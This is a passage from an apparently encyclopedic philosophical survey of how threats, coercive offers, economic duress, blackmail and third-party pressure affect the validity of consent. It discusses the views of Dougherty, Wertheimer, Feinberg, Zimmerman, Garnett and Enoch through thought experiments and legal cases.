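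The owner faces the same loss in both cases and may be equally frightened, but the consent seems valid in *Boycott* and invalid in *Slander*. Kiener and Patterson agree, and think the law should also treat the two agreements differently. Feinberg's measures don't distinguish the cases, because the pressure and the burden are the same. Anderson's test doesn't obviously help either, since a single customer has little power to restrict what the owner can do.

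The owner deliberates in the same way in *Boycott* and *Slander*, which counts against saying that the owner acts voluntarily only in *Boycott*. If "voluntary" just means free from wrongful threats, then calling the consent in *Slander* involuntary only repeats that the owner gave it under duress. A defender of a non-moralised account could also say that the two choices are equally voluntary and that something else makes the consent invalid in *Slander*. This may well be true, but the defender would then give up the idea that pressure explains the difference in validity.

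Perhaps the difference is that in *Slander*, Uncool is trying to control the owner by illegitimate means. Two more of Dougherty's examples count against this:

- In *Warning*, Angry knows that they will lose control and smash Victim's glasses unless Victim lets Angry pinch them. Angry tells Victim this only because they don't want Victim's glasses broken.
- In *Reputation*, Trustworthy tells Fearful, correctly, that Menace tends to smash the glasses of people who refuse to be pinched. Fearful then lets Menace do it.

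Angry is not trying to obtain consent, and Menace may have no intentions about Fearful's decision at all. On Nozick's conditions, Angry has not coerced anyone, because Angry did not attach the penalty to make refusal less attractive. So an attempt to manipulate cannot be what invalidates the consent in these cases. But Angry would still wrong Victim by pinching them, and Menace would wrong Fearful.

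The person making the threat may even be justified. In another of Dougherty's cases, a mafioso will kill Pawn unless Pawn threatens a club owner. Pawn must sincerely threaten to smash the club's windows if the owner refuses to let Pawn into the VIP area. Pawn may be justified in making the threat to stay alive, but the owner's consent is still invalid.

Wertheimer could accept these verdicts, because smashing someone's glasses or windows violates their rights. In *Distant Bomb*, which is harder for him to explain, a terrorist has planted a bomb in a city centre and will detonate it unless a farmer agrees to be pinched. The explosion would not violate the farmer's rights, but the farmer's consent is surely invalid. Wertheimer might reply that the farmer has a right not to have other people's lives depend on whether they accept a pinch. That reply is close to Dougherty's own explanation, which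 is based on the link the terrorist has made between the explosion and the farmer's refusal.

### The Complaint Principle

Dougherty's explanation begins with the complaints people can have against each other. You have a complaint, in his sense, when you have moral grounds for objecting to how someone has treated you, whether or not you say anything. Being hurt does not by itself give you a complaint. If someone you have a crush on gets together with somebody else, you may be heartbroken, but you normally have no complaint against the new partner.

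Suppose Victim lets Bully pinch them only because Bully wrongfully threatened to damage their glasses. Victim's consent would normally answer any complaint about the pinch. But Bully cannot rely on consent obtained through a wrongful threat, so Victim's complaint stands.

Dougherty generalises this as the Complaint Principle. In its final form, X's consent to Y's doing something is invalid, unless a special exception applies, if:

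1. X consents only because someone is imposing a penalty on X's refusal;
2. X has a legitimate complaint against someone's making the penalty conditional on that refusal;
3. this complaint concerns the way the penalty changes X's incentives for refusing.

The exception is for some threats by third parties, where X sincerely authorises Y to act on X's behalf in circumstances Y cannot control.

Condition 1 requires that the threat make a difference. Suppose you invite your father to stay because you want to see him, and he then threatens to destroy your childhood possessions if you back out. If you would have let him stay anyway, he is not trespassing when he arrives.

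Condition 2 explains *Distant Bomb*. The farmer has good reason not to contribute to other people's deaths, and the terrorist has used that reason to make refusal almost certainly wrong. The farmer would have a similar complaint if the terrorist made the explosion depend on whether the farmer grew barley. Condition 2 also explains why *Boycott* differs from *Slander*. The owner may dislike losing a customer but has no legitimate complaint about Uncool's threat to go elsewhere.

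Dougherty added condition 3 because a proposal can wrong someone in ways unrelated to how it influences them. In one variation on *Boycott*, the owner's spouse makes the threat in a setting where it humiliates the owner. In another, Uncool had promised never to threaten the owner, even legitimately. In both cases, the owner has a complaint about the humiliation or the broken promise but not about the consequences of refusing, so Dougherty thinks the consent is valid.

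The principle may look circular, since it explains why consent is invalid by saying that someone obtained it wrongfully. Dougherty replies that whether the consent gave Bully permission to pinch Victim is a separate question from whether Bully may use threats to get what they want. It would be wrong for Bully to control any of Victim's choices by threatening to smash their glasses, so Bully may not control Victim's consent in this way.

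This answers the charge of circularity, but as Dougherty admits, it relies heavily on a separate theory of when threats are wrong. We don't need much of a theory to condemn Bully. In harder cases, two people could accept the Complaint Principle but disagree about whether the consent is valid, because they disagree about whether there is a legitimate complaint.

Dougherty also leaves out Wertheimer's requirement that giving in be reasonable. He thinks it makes sense to expect some resistance from people who harm others under threat and then ask to be excused, but someone who consents is not asking to be excused for anything. So on his 2019 view, the goldfish threat invalidates the woman's consent if it is the only reason she agrees.

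### When the person consenting is unsure

The Complaint Principle assumes that people know what will happen if they refuse, but often they don't. A robber may be bluffing, or someone may hint at a threat in a way they can later deny. Wertheimer discussed a man who threatens to spin the cylinder of a revolver holding a single bullet and then fire, so his victim does not know whether refusing would mean being shot.

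For such cases, Dougherty proposes the Subjective Principle. X's consent to Y is invalid if:

1. X believes, or gives some probability to the idea, that X would suffer a penalty for refusing;
2. the penalty would be illegitimate, meaning that it would wrong X;
3. this belief or probability causes X to consent.

He argues that people must give consent of their own free will. Someone made to dance at gunpoint is equally coerced whether or not the gun is loaded, because coercion depends on what they think will happen. The principle gives only a sufficient condition for invalidity, so consent can also be invalid for other reasons.

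The legitimacy of a penalty does not depend on what the person consenting thinks. Suppose the player who takes the steroids test has good but misleading evidence that the coach has no authority to drop anyone. The player thinks the threat is improper, but the consent is still valid. A person may therefore be unable to tell whether their own consent is valid.

Dougherty thinks that fear can invalidate consent even if the person who receives the consent did not mean to cause it. A violent husband may see himself as fundamentally decent and not realise that his wife is afraid to refuse him. A boss who offers an employee an undeserved benefit in return for sex may intend no threat, but the employee may reason that a boss who breaks the rules for sex could also break them to retaliate.

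Dougherty thinks fear can invalidate consent even when the recipient did not cause it. In one example, Ally emails a new roommate, Leo, agreeing to lend Leo a bread-maker, but only because a previous roommate bullied Ally for refusing a similar request. Leo has done nothing to frighten Ally, and cannot offer reassurance because Ally is leaving for a retreat where nobody can contact them. Dougherty still thinks Leo lacks valid consent to use the machine.

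Dougherty applies the same view to people with no evidence for their fears. If you can see that someone is agreeing because they are terrified of you, you can't justify going ahead by pointing out that their terror is unfounded. This is convincing when you know about the fear, but harder to accept when you don't know and have no way of finding out. He compares that case to going home from a party in someone else's jacket because it looks identical to yours. You are not to blame, but you have to return it. He concedes that his principle puts the interests of the person consenting ahead of those of someone who acts in good faith, and that he has no decisive argument for doing so.

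Dougherty (2024) develops these ideas in *Consent under Duress*. His "expansive approach" counts more cases of acting on consent given under duress as misconduct. He also considers minor duress, duress from natural causes or social norms, and duress that exists only in the mind of the person consenting. On his "scalar approach", minor duress can partially invalidate consent. He had already suggested in his 2020 article that consent might make an act less gravely wrong without making it permissible.

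Allowing degrees of misconduct makes it less awkward to have no minimum for duress. The man who threatens the goldfish can be guilty of misconduct without having done something as bad as a man who threatens to kill his girlfriend.

### Coercion as more than one concept

Some disagreements about coercion may persist because people are asking different questions. Ferzan takes this idea from the legal scholar Mitchell Berman, who argued in 2002 that people use claims about coercion sometimes to condemn the coercer and sometimes to excuse the person who gave in.

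Berman's examples show that pressure can be wrongful without excusing the person who gives in to it, and the reverse. Charles acts wrongly when he threatens to throw eggs at David's house unless David kills Edward, but the threat would not excuse David if he committed the murder. Many criminal lawyers would excuse a driver who runs over two people to escape a falling rock, even though nobody has wronged the driver, just as they would if another person had threatened to kill the driver.

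Ferzan adapts the distinction to consent. A victim who consents has done nothing that needs excusing, so Ferzan drops Berman's idea of an excuse and asks whether the threat undermined the victim's choice. She suspects that it takes less to undermine consent than to excuse a crime, because the person consenting bears the harm instead of passing it on to someone else. She quotes a draft revision of the Model Penal Code, which covers threats that would make a person "of ordinary resolution" submit.

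A man who pesters his date for sex may act wrongly even if his persistence does not undermine her choice. Ferzan thinks this explains some public arguments about such cases. One side says that the woman could have left, the other says that the man behaved badly, and both may be right.

Ferzan adds that a coercer may not take advantage of consent obtained through a wrongful threat, even if the threat was too weak to undermine the other person's choice. She compares this to the legal maxim that no one may profit from their own wrong. In the goldfish case, the woman has waived her right, but the man would still act wrongly by having sex with her. Ferzan treats this as a lesser wrong than rape.

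This helpfully separates the seriousness of a threat from its wrongfulness. But if the man still has a duty to the woman not to act on her consent, it is hard to see how her consent is valid in the usual sense of releasing him from his duty. Ferzan's view then looks fairly close to partial validity. She and Dougherty agree that the man may not go ahead, and that what he does is less serious than if he had threatened her life.

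### Economic duress

Contract lawyers have to decide when hard bargaining becomes duress. For a long time, the common law treated only threats of harms such as death, injury or imprisonment as duress. Courts later extended duress to financial pressure, but usually only if the conduct behind it was wrongful.

Two of the American cases that Kiener and Patterson discuss resemble *Boycott* and *Slander*. In *Gruver v. Midas*, a company proposed changes to a franchise agreement and was entitled to end the franchise if the other side broke its terms. The court found nothing wrongful in this. In *Totem Marine v. Alyeska*, a company withheld payment from a business it knew was in dire financial straits, which the company had helped to cause. The Alaska Supreme Court found this to be improper pressure.

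Kiener and Patterson explain duress as the disqualification of the party who applies the pressure. They take the idea from the 17th-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, who thought that people could make themselves unfit to acquire a right by the way they obtained consent. Their argument has five premises:

1. To claim a contractual right against someone, you need the authority to demand that they perform.
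2. You have this authority only if you obtained their consent properly, which includes treating them as someone able to make their own decisions.
3. If you used improper pressure, you lack the authority and are disqualified from claiming the right.
4. The other party can invoke your disqualification and cancel the contract, or waive it and keep the contract. They may invoke it only if they had no adequate legal remedy that they should have used first.
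5. What counts as improper pressure, and as an adequate remedy, depends on the relationship.

A police officer who tortures a suspect into confessing may not use the confession. Kiener and Patterson think we can say this without deciding whether torture overpowered the suspect's will, because the problem is the officer's claim to use the confession. Similarly, someone who threatens another person into signing a contract has no standing to hold that person to it.

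The argument fits the rule that contracts made under threat are voidable. Kiener and Patterson compare waiving the disqualification to forgiveness. The argument also explains why the same tactic can be acceptable in one setting and not in another. Two large companies may bargain aggressively and can be expected to go to court, while a trustee who applies even mild pressure may lose the right to rely on a beneficiary's agreement. Employees and consumers fall in between, and those less able to defend themselves get more protection.

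It is doubtful whether the account extends to all consent. A business can decide next month whether to keep a contract. Victim can later forgive Bully for pinching them, but cannot decide then that Bully was permitted to do it. This is no objection to Kiener and Patterson's account of duress, since they are writing about contracts, but it suggests that disqualification works best where someone is still asking for performance.

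Premise 5 also leaves a lot undecided. Kiener and Patterson would disqualify a business that creates someone's distress to exploit it, or that uses the threat of prosecution as leverage. These results seem right, but we reach them because we already know which tactics are improper.

### Blackmail

In blackmail, the threatened act may be permissible or even a duty. Dougherty imagines a politician who has sent a racist email. The recipient threatens to share it with the media unless the politician lets the recipient look at them naked. The public has an interest in seeing the email, and the politician would have no complaint if the recipient simply released it. But the politician's consent is surely invalid.

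Read strictly, Wertheimer's test has the same problem here as the moral baseline had with Stevens's blackmailers, because the politician has no right to have the email kept secret. Wertheimer distinguished the morality of an action from the morality of proposing it, which allows us to say that the blackmailer may release the email but may not bargain with it. This distinction describes the problem but doesn't explain why the bargain is wrong.

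The Complaint Principle gives the right answer if the politician has a complaint about the condition attached to the email's release. Dougherty thinks the politician does, but says he cannot explain why. His reply to the charge of circularity depended on a separate account of why threats are wrong, and he has no such account for this case.

Anderson would ask where the blackmailer's power comes from. Threatening to reveal someone's homosexuality or ancestry in a society that would persecute them for it is much like threatening force. A victim who is hiding their own misconduct has put themselves in the blackmailer's power, and Anderson thinks this case is different and probably less important. That distinction may be reasonable for a theory of social power, but it does not explain why the politician's consent is invalid, since the politician alone is to blame for the email.

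Courts have had similar difficulties. In *Shasta Water Co. v. Croke* (1954), a company threatened someone with criminal prosecution over an unrelated matter to get them to agree to pay an alleged debt. The court held that the agreement was void even if the debt was real. In *Al Nehayan v. Kent* (2018), an English court asked whether the demand had reasonable grounds, and whether reasonable and honest people would think the threat a proper way to reinforce it. Kiener and Patterson point out that this leaves us to work out what is reasonable and proper. They offer disqualification as a more principled basis, but they too assume from the outset that blackmail wrongs its victim.

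The cases suggest that it may matter whether the threat is related to the demand. A coach's threat to drop a player is related to the steroids test, because the test bears on who should be on the team. A creditor can threaten to sue for a debt, but the prosecution in *Shasta* had nothing to do with what the company was owed. The philosopher Sarah Conly, whom Ferzan discusses, similarly argues that employers may threaten to fire people for playing video games at work but not for supporting the wrong basketball team. If the politician's blackmailer had demanded a public apology for the email, the proposal would seem much less objectionable.

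This cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose Uncool threatens to stop coming to the club unless the owner donates to Uncool's favourite charity. The donation has nothing to do with the club, but customers may take their money elsewhere for almost any reason. It is far from obvious that the owner's consent to the donation would be invalid.

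## Can an offer coerce?

Many philosophers think that threats can coerce and offers cannot. Tretyakov (2018), in *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?*, traces the reasoning to Nozick:

1. Coercing someone reduces their freedom by taking options away from them.
2. An offer adds an option and takes none away.
3. So an offer cannot coerce.

If this is right, an employer who offers a starving person dangerous work for very low pay only adds to that person's options. Anyone who thinks the employer coerces the worker has to reject one of the premises or show that the employer did more than make an offer.

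### Does coercion always take away options?

Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, rejects the first premise. He imagines a prisoner who has spent most of her life in jail and is terrified of leaving. During a riot, another inmate threatens to beat her up unless she escapes, so she escapes. The inmate has clearly coerced her, but she now has far more options than she had in prison.

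Following Dougherty, one could reply that the inmate still took away the combined option of staying in jail and staying safe. Garnett gives two further cases against this reply. In one, a traveller hands over his money to a highwayman who, unknown to anyone, would have dropped dead of a heart attack if the traveller had refused. The traveller could have kept both his money and his life, but the highwayman still coerced him. In the other, the traveller tells the highwayman to go ahead and shoot. He has lost the option of keeping both, but the highwayman has not coerced him into anything.

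A defender of the premise might say that a threat removes an option as far as the victim can tell. That accounts for the heart attack case, but it makes coercion depend on what people believe about their alternatives, and an offer can also leave someone believing they have only one bearable option.

The second premise depends on when we start counting a person's options, though it seems safer than the first. If an employer has spent the previous week closing off a worker's other prospects, its job offer adds to the options the worker has now, but the worker may still have fewer than before that week.

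### The lecherous millionaire

Feinberg rejected as dogma the view that coercion must immediately reduce a person's freedom on balance. In his best-known example, a woman's child will die without surgery that she cannot afford. A millionaire offers to pay for it if she becomes his mistress for a time. He did not make the child ill or set the price of the operation, and if she refuses he will do nothing. Feinberg compared him to a gunman who points a pistol at a healthy child's head and makes the same demand, and thought the mother has no more choice in one case than in the other.

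*Coercion, compulsion, force* explains that Feinberg pictured the mother's options as railway tracks. Before the offer, her only track leads to her child's death. The millionaire builds a second track, and she can avoid that death only by taking it. She has more options than before and may well be glad of the new one. Feinberg therefore called the proposal a "freedom-enhancing coercive offer".

In the passages that Tretyakov quotes, Feinberg looked for a coercive effect, a coercive intention and a coercive mechanism. The proposal has the effect, because refusing is intolerable for the mother, and the millionaire has the intention, because he wants to force her to do what he wants. Feinberg was less sure about the mechanism, because the millionaire, unlike the gunman, did not create the danger he exploits. Feinberg admitted that this makes the millionaire an opportunist and the case borderline,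 but he thought the millionaire had manipulated the mother's options enough to count as coercing her.

Feinberg did not conclude that the mother's consent is invalid. He thought that exploiting someone's vulnerability usually invalidates their consent if the exploiter also created it, but otherwise usually only makes the consent less voluntary. The mother's consent would give the millionaire a defence to a charge of rape, but he could not sue her for breaking the agreement. Wertheimer reached the same conclusion, according to *Coercion and coercive offers*, although he thought that whether the proposal is an offer or a threat depends on the baseline. Gauthier writes in *Just Bargains* that virtually all social theorists deny that a disadvantaged person's consent to a coercive offer is legitimate, but Feinberg's position is at least a partial exception.

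Feinberg's measure of pressure also causes problems when applied to offers. Suppose the child's death would be a harm of 100 to the mother and the affair a harm of 40. The coercive pressure is then 60, the difference between the two harms, whether she faces the gunman or the millionaire. But if a kind surgeon offered to operate for a dollar, the pressure to accept would be nearly 100. Feinberg avoided calling the surgeon coercive by limiting coercive offers to those that force a choice between two evils. Tretyakov objects that this is a stipulation, since a wonderful offer can put as much psychological pressure on someone as a terrible one. The restriction is sensible, but it doesn't explain why the millionaire coerces the mother when an illness that forces a choice between two evils does not.

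### Exploitation, and the cost of refusing to honour consent

Many people would say that the millionaire exploits the mother rather than coerces her. Wertheimer defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests keeping the word "coercion" for threats and saying that offers made from a much stronger bargaining position are very likely to be exploitative. But even if the millionaire exploits the mother, we still have to decide whether her consent is valid, because people can give valid consent to unfair deals.

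Treating the mother's consent as invalid could be bad for her. If it is invalid, the millionaire would gravely wrong her by going ahead, even if she is determined to save her child this way. If he accepts this and keeps his money, the child dies. Wertheimer's point about the cancer patient seems to apply, since the mother would lose the power to make a bargain when she most needs it.

However, a gunman's victim also benefits from being able to give in, and hardly anyone thinks that this makes the victim's consent valid. The cases may differ in what would happen if everyone knew that such consent was invalid. Gunmen would have less reason to threaten people, which would benefit potential victims. Millionaires would have less reason to make offers like this one, and a mother with no other hope would lose her only chance, unless the millionaire would pay for the surgery even without the affair.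 The reply is fairly strong if such millionaires are rare, but it only shows that recognising her consent is useful to her. Someone could accept that and still think that the millionaire has no right to rely on her consent.

### Stranding a worker and finding one

For an offer to count as coercive, Zimmerman's account requires more of the proposer than Feinberg's does. Zimmerman wanted to be able to ask whether capitalists coerce their workers before deciding what rights workers have. He argued that if coercion were a moral concept, a dispute that seems to be about freedom would really be about those rights. So he kept the statistical baseline and added a second comparison, with another situation the recipient might have been in instead.

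Write b for how well Q does in the actual situation before the proposal, a for how well Q does by agreeing, and s for how well Q would have done in the alternative situation. P's offer coerces Q if:

1. a is above b, so Q gains by agreeing;
2. s is well above a, so Q would strongly prefer to have been in the alternative situation;
3. the alternative is feasible, given history, technology and the economy;
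4. P actively prevents Q from being in it.

The slave owner's proposal meets these conditions, with freedom as the alternative situation.

Zimmerman illustrated the fourth condition with two employers on an island, in a passage that Tretyakov reproduces. A kidnaps Q, leaves him on the beach near A's factory, and returns the next day to offer him a job. All the jobs on the island are much worse than those Q could get on the mainland. In the other version, B, who owns the island's only other factory, sees Q's plight and makes him an equally bad offer before A does. Suppose starving is worth −100 to Q, either job −30, and work on the mainland 0. Both offers then improve Q's position by 70, and s is 0 in both cases. But only A prevented Q from working on the mainland, so A both coerces and exploits him, while B only exploits him.

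The alternatives to capitalist employment that Zimmerman had in mind were cooperatives and communal enterprises. Capitalists might prevent workers from having these by obstructing attempts to set them up, and might worsen workers' position in other ways, such as by breaking unions or threatening to move factories overseas. Zimmerman left open whether capitalists who just decline to finance cooperatives are preventing an alternative or merely not helping. He accepted that if they are merely not helping, their wage offers are at most exploitative.

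### What counts as preventing?

One objection is that A's kidnapping does the coercing, and the job offer only takes advantage of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about an employer who prevents people from building boats to leave an island, and suggests that the disagreement may be largely verbal. The choice of words matters less if we ask whether Q's consent is valid. A owes Q passage home and is using the lack of it to get Q's agreement, so A's proposal is a threat when measured against the moral baseline. This reaches Zimmerman's verdict without any coercive offers, but it requires the kind of moral judgement he was trying to avoid.

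The legal scholar Lawrence Alexander raised a more damaging objection. B also stops Q from taking the contents of B's safe, which might pay for a boat. If this counts as preventing Q from being better off, B coerces him. An encyclopedia entry on the debate, also called *Coercive Wage Offers*, points out that almost every employer would then be coercing its workers, because most workers would prefer to start out owning their employer's capital.

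Alexander considered a narrower reading, on which P prevents Q from having something only if Q would have had it if P did not exist. This excludes the money B made by building a factory, which would not exist without B. But it includes the land B occupies, which leads to strange results. If Q owned the land instead and B had to work for him, Q would be coercing B. If they owned half each, they could be coercing each other.

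In his 1983 reply, which Tretyakov quotes, Zimmerman conceded that his distinction breaks down when one person controls all of a scarce resource. He suggested asking how the monopoly came about. On his proposal, if P bought up every well on an island and charges thirsty people a ruinous price, P coerces them. If someone gave P all the wells, or a disaster destroyed everyone else's, P only exploits them. A daughter who inherited the wells from P and charged the same price would therefore not be coercing her customers. The history may affect how much we blame each owner, but it is hard to see why the customers' consent should become more valid when the daughter takes over.

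Joan McGregor thinks the origin of bargaining power doesn't matter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her account, a stronger party coerces a weaker one by taking advantage of the weaker party's dependence on it and its own ability to influence whether the weaker party suffers some serious evil, such as loss of life or health. On this account, both employers on the island coerce Q. This avoids the puzzle about inheritance but brings back the problem of the cancer patient, since a surgeon with no competitors has the same kind of power.

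Labour markets are harder still, because there is usually no kidnapper. *Coercive Wage Offers* describes two ways of extending the idea. Ann Cudd looks at how the structure of capitalism restricts access to land and materials, whatever individual capitalists intend. G. A. Cohen argues that workers could be collectively unfree even if any one worker could leave the working class, because they could not all leave. Either could be right about freedom, but neither gives a reason to think that a particular employer should not rely on a particular worker's consent.

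### Subjection to another person's will

Garnett thinks that people on opposite sides of these disputes often have different concepts of coercion in mind. One is coercion as a wrong, which can invalidate agreements. He accepts a moralised account of this concept, much like Wertheimer's. The other is coercion as something bad for the coerced person, because part of a good life is not having to serve other people's purposes. He compares this distinction to one about autonomy. Making a child eat her broccoli is bad for her in one respect, since it is good for children to make some decisions themselves, but making an adult eat broccoli also violates her right to decide.

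In the second sense, which Garnett calls subjection to a foreign will, A coerces B into doing x if:

1. B does x because B believes it is the only way to avoid something unacceptably bad;
2. A has intentionally got B to do x by helping to make this belief true or, if it is false, by helping to make B believe it;
3. A is not motivated only by considerations that also effectively motivate B.

Threatening to pour away someone's tea fails the first condition, because they could easily give up the tea. Warning a traveller about an unsafe bridge fails the second, unless the speaker sabotaged the bridge or is lying about it. Giving a painkiller to a person in agony just to relieve the pain fails the third. If the giver also wants to test a new drug, and the patient does not share that aim, the patient is subject to the giver's will in the testing.

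An offer can meet all three conditions. Garnett describes a man in extreme poverty who sells a kidney for $1,000, far below the market price, because he sees no other source of income. Although the buyer did not make the man poor, his offer made selling a kidney a way out of poverty, and he made it to get a kidney rather than to relieve the man's poverty. The buyer has therefore subjected the man to his will. If the buyer had offered a million dollars, the man would have had just as little choice, but it would be much harder to say that the buyer was exploiting him. Millum and Garnett (2019), in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, add that someone who gains very little from a deal may not be taking unfair advantage, even if the other person had no acceptable alternative.

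People can also suffer wrongful coercion without subjection. In another of Garnett's cases, a customs official threatens to seize a very rich traveller's necktie unless he pays a $100 bribe. A new tie would cost $110, so he pays. The official has wronged him, and he is entitled to his money back, but he could easily have refused.

Subjection does not by itself make consent invalid. In Millum and Garnett's example, a patient with acute appendicitis can validly consent to an operation even if this means being subject to the surgeon's will. They treat subjection as a harm to weigh against the benefits of the deal. A starving man who takes degrading work in return for food is probably better off overall, but he is worse off in one respect because someone else now controls him. Garnett adds that very severe subjection may also violate a person's rights.

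The third condition has the odd consequence that coercion can depend on a hidden motive. Suppose a friend arranges the kidney sale to save the poor man from starving, and the poor man is happy for him to take a small cut. Garnett says that this is not coercion, but that it would be if the friend secretly cared only about the money. This seems plausible as a description of their relationship, but the poor man has the same alternatives in both cases and may never learn his friend's motive.

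The accounts give these verdicts on the millionaire and the two employers:

| Account | Millionaire | Employer who strands the worker | Employer who finds the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats only, on the moral baseline | Does not coerce, if he owes the child nothing | Coerces | Coerces only if he owes the worker help |
| Feinberg | Coerces, but the consent is usually valid | Coerces, and the consent is usually invalid | Coerces, but the consent is usually valid |
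| Zimmerman | Exploits | Coerces and exploits | Exploits |
| McGregor | Coerces | Coerces | Coerces |
| Garnett, coercion as subjection | Coerces | Coerces | Coerces |

In judging the island case, Garnett assumes that the worker has only one offer. If both employers offered him a job he could accept, he would not be subject to either of them. Garnett agrees that competition between employers tends to make work less coercive.

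Someone who thinks the mother's consent to the millionaire is invalid might make a stronger case by comparing him to a blackmailer than to a gunman. Perhaps he is allowed to keep his money but not to trade a child's life for sex, just as the politician's blackmailer is allowed to release the email but not to bargain with it. This seems right to many people, but it needs the same explanation that Dougherty could not give for blackmail.

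### When an extra option does harm

An extra option can leave a person worse off even if they don't want to use it, because other people may act on it. This weakens the claim that an offer cannot reduce freedom, which is persuasive partly because people can ignore options they don't want. The economist Thomas Schelling used the secret ballot to illustrate the point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A voter who cannot prove how they voted cannot sell their vote, and a thug has little to gain by threatening them. The secrecy has to be compulsory, because if voters could choose to show their ballots, the thug could insist on seeing them.

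Gerald Dworkin argued in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982) that new options bring new responsibilities. Once parents can test for a genetic disorder before birth, for example, others may hold them responsible for having a child who has it. David Velleman made a related argument in *Against the Right to Die* (1992). If someone invites you to dinner, you can no longer stay at home without turning them down. Velleman worried that a patient who is offered euthanasia can similarly no longer stay alive without refusing it, and may feel obliged to justify that choice.

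If Velleman is right, the second premise of the standard argument is false, because every offer takes away the option of going without the thing offered and not having refused it. This loss is usually trivial, but not for the mother. Before the millionaire's offer, nobody could have blamed her for her child's death. Now, if she refuses, her relatives may ask why she didn't accept, and she may ask herself too.

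Simon Rippon applied this reasoning to kidney sales in *Imposing Options on People in Poverty* (2014). A debtor can truthfully say that there is nothing left to sell if selling a kidney is illegal, but once it is legal, creditors and relatives can treat the kidney as an asset and press the debtor to sell it. Suppose that without a market, a creditor would reluctantly wait for the money, an outcome worth −10 to the debtor. With a market, the creditor refuses to wait, so the debtor must choose between selling a kidney, at −30, and eviction, at −50. Selling leaves the debtor 20 better off than eviction would, but 20 worse off than if nobody had been allowed to buy kidneys. So even if each seller chooses the best available option, the market may not benefit them.

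The strength of this argument depends on how others would behave. A debtor who would be evicted even if organ sales were illegal is worse off under a ban, because they lose a way to pay. The law could also forbid creditors to demand that debtors sell their organs, though it would be harder to stop families from making the same demand. Dworkin himself defended organ sales in later work, so a person can accept that options can harm people without supporting a ban. The argument also does not show that the buyer coerces the seller, since the buyer may have offered a fair price and never met the creditor whose demands made the seller accept it.

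## Threats and pressure from third parties

A soldier points a gun at a refugee and orders him to leave the country. An aid worker offers to smuggle the refugee across the border, and he agrees. He would have stayed if nobody had threatened him, but Gerver (2026), in *Consent Under Pressure*, thinks his consent to the aid worker seems valid. If the soldier had instead used the gun to make the refugee hand over his wallet, the refugee's consent would have been invalid, though he would have been just as frightened.

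Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, explains why this is puzzling. If someone is not competent to consent, their "yes" has no effect, whoever hears it. If coercion cancels consent in the same way, it shouldn't matter whether the refugee says yes to the soldier or to the aid worker. In Enoch's example, Badguy threatens to beat up Goodguy, and Goodguy hires a bodyguard. Hardly anyone thinks Goodguy can refuse to pay the bodyguard on the grounds that Badguy frightened him into the contract. Enoch also has the practical worry that most agreements have some injustice in the background, so very little consent would be valid if a wrong by anyone could invalidate it.

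### A teapot and a pinch

Dougherty gives two cases that any solution should explain. In *Crockery Dilemma*, Bully threatens to smash Victim's vase unless Bystander smashes Victim's teapot. Bystander knows about the threat but can't stop Bully. Victim asks Bystander to smash the teapot, and this consent seems valid. In *Third-Party Acquiescence*, Bully will smash Victim's glasses unless Victim asks Stranger for a pinch. Stranger knows that the request alone will save the glasses. Victim makes the request, but Stranger would still wrong Victim by pinching Victim.

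The teapot case is a counterexample to the view that wrongful threats always invalidate consent, and the pinch case shows that threats can invalidate consent even when they don't come from the person receiving it. Dougherty's Complaint Principle would make the consent in both cases invalid, so he adds an exception, the Authorization Principle. Under this principle, Y has X's valid consent to do something if X sincerely authorises Y to do it as an extension of X's own agency, in circumstances beyond Y's control.

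We can test whether a request is sincere by asking what Victim would have the other person do if Victim controlled that person's actions. Victim would have Bystander smash the teapot, because that saves the vase, but would not have Stranger do any pinching, because the glasses are already safe. The principle never helps the person who makes the threat, because a victim who could control Bully would make Bully withdraw it.

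Dougherty considered saying that Bystander acts permissibly without valid consent, like a doctor who treats a patient who is too drunk to consent. He rejected this because most people think Bystander straightforwardly has Victim's consent. He admits that the exception is inelegant but denies that it is ad hoc. Bystander did what Victim asked and could not have given Victim any more control, which is a good answer to a complaint about the teapot.

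Bajaj and Tomlin object that consent doesn't usually require wanting anything. If Joan asks whether she may come in and Andrew coldly replies "If you must", she may come in, even though he has made clear that he would rather she didn't. They think Dougherty needs to explain why a sincere desire becomes necessary once a third party makes a threat.

### Consenting to one thing rather than another

Enoch thinks the puzzle arises because we describe consent too coarsely. On his account, people always consent to one thing rather than another, even if they don't state the alternative. Someone who buys a coffee agrees to pay and have the coffee rather than keep the money and stay thirsty.

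Goodguy consents to paying the bodyguard rather than keeping his money and facing Badguy unprotected, but not to paying rather than never having been under threat. According to Enoch, which alternative matters depends on what Goodguy is entitled to from the person he is dealing with. He has a right against Badguy to keep his money and stay unharmed, and he never agreed to pay Badguy rather than have both. But he has no right against the bodyguard that Badguy leave him alone. For the bodyguard, the threat is just part of the circumstances, as a natural disaster would be. If Goodguy later sues Badguy for the bodyguard's fee, Badguy can't defend himself by saying Goodguy agreed to pay it.

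Enoch imagines a text message ordering Goodguy to pay an anonymous man standing nearby. Goodguy agrees to the same thing whoever the man is, but the man has no right to the money if he turns out to be Badguy. Enoch uses this case to rule out the explanation that Goodguy agrees to different things when he pays different people.

This account gives the same results as Dougherty's for the teapot and the pinch. Victim consents to losing the teapot rather than the vase, and Bystander has nothing better to offer. Stranger could hear the request and do nothing, which would leave Victim with unbroken glasses and no pinch. Victim is entitled to that outcome from Stranger and never agreed to be pinched instead of getting it. However, like the moral baseline, the account is not very informative until we know what people owe each other.

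Enoch and Dougherty disagree about whether consent is valid when the person who receives it doesn't know about the threat. Suppose Badguy orders Goodguy to pay a bystander who is unaware of the threat. Enoch is less sure of this case but thinks the consent is valid. If Goodguy explains that evening, the bystander should return the money, just as someone who innocently picked up a stash of cash should return it on learning whose it was. By the same reasoning, a Stranger who doesn't know about Bully's threat has valid consent to the pinch. Dougherty's principle makes consent depend on what Victim sincerely wants, so on his view even this Stranger lacks valid consent. His view protects Victim better, but it means that Stranger can wrong Victim by doing exactly what Victim seemed to want.

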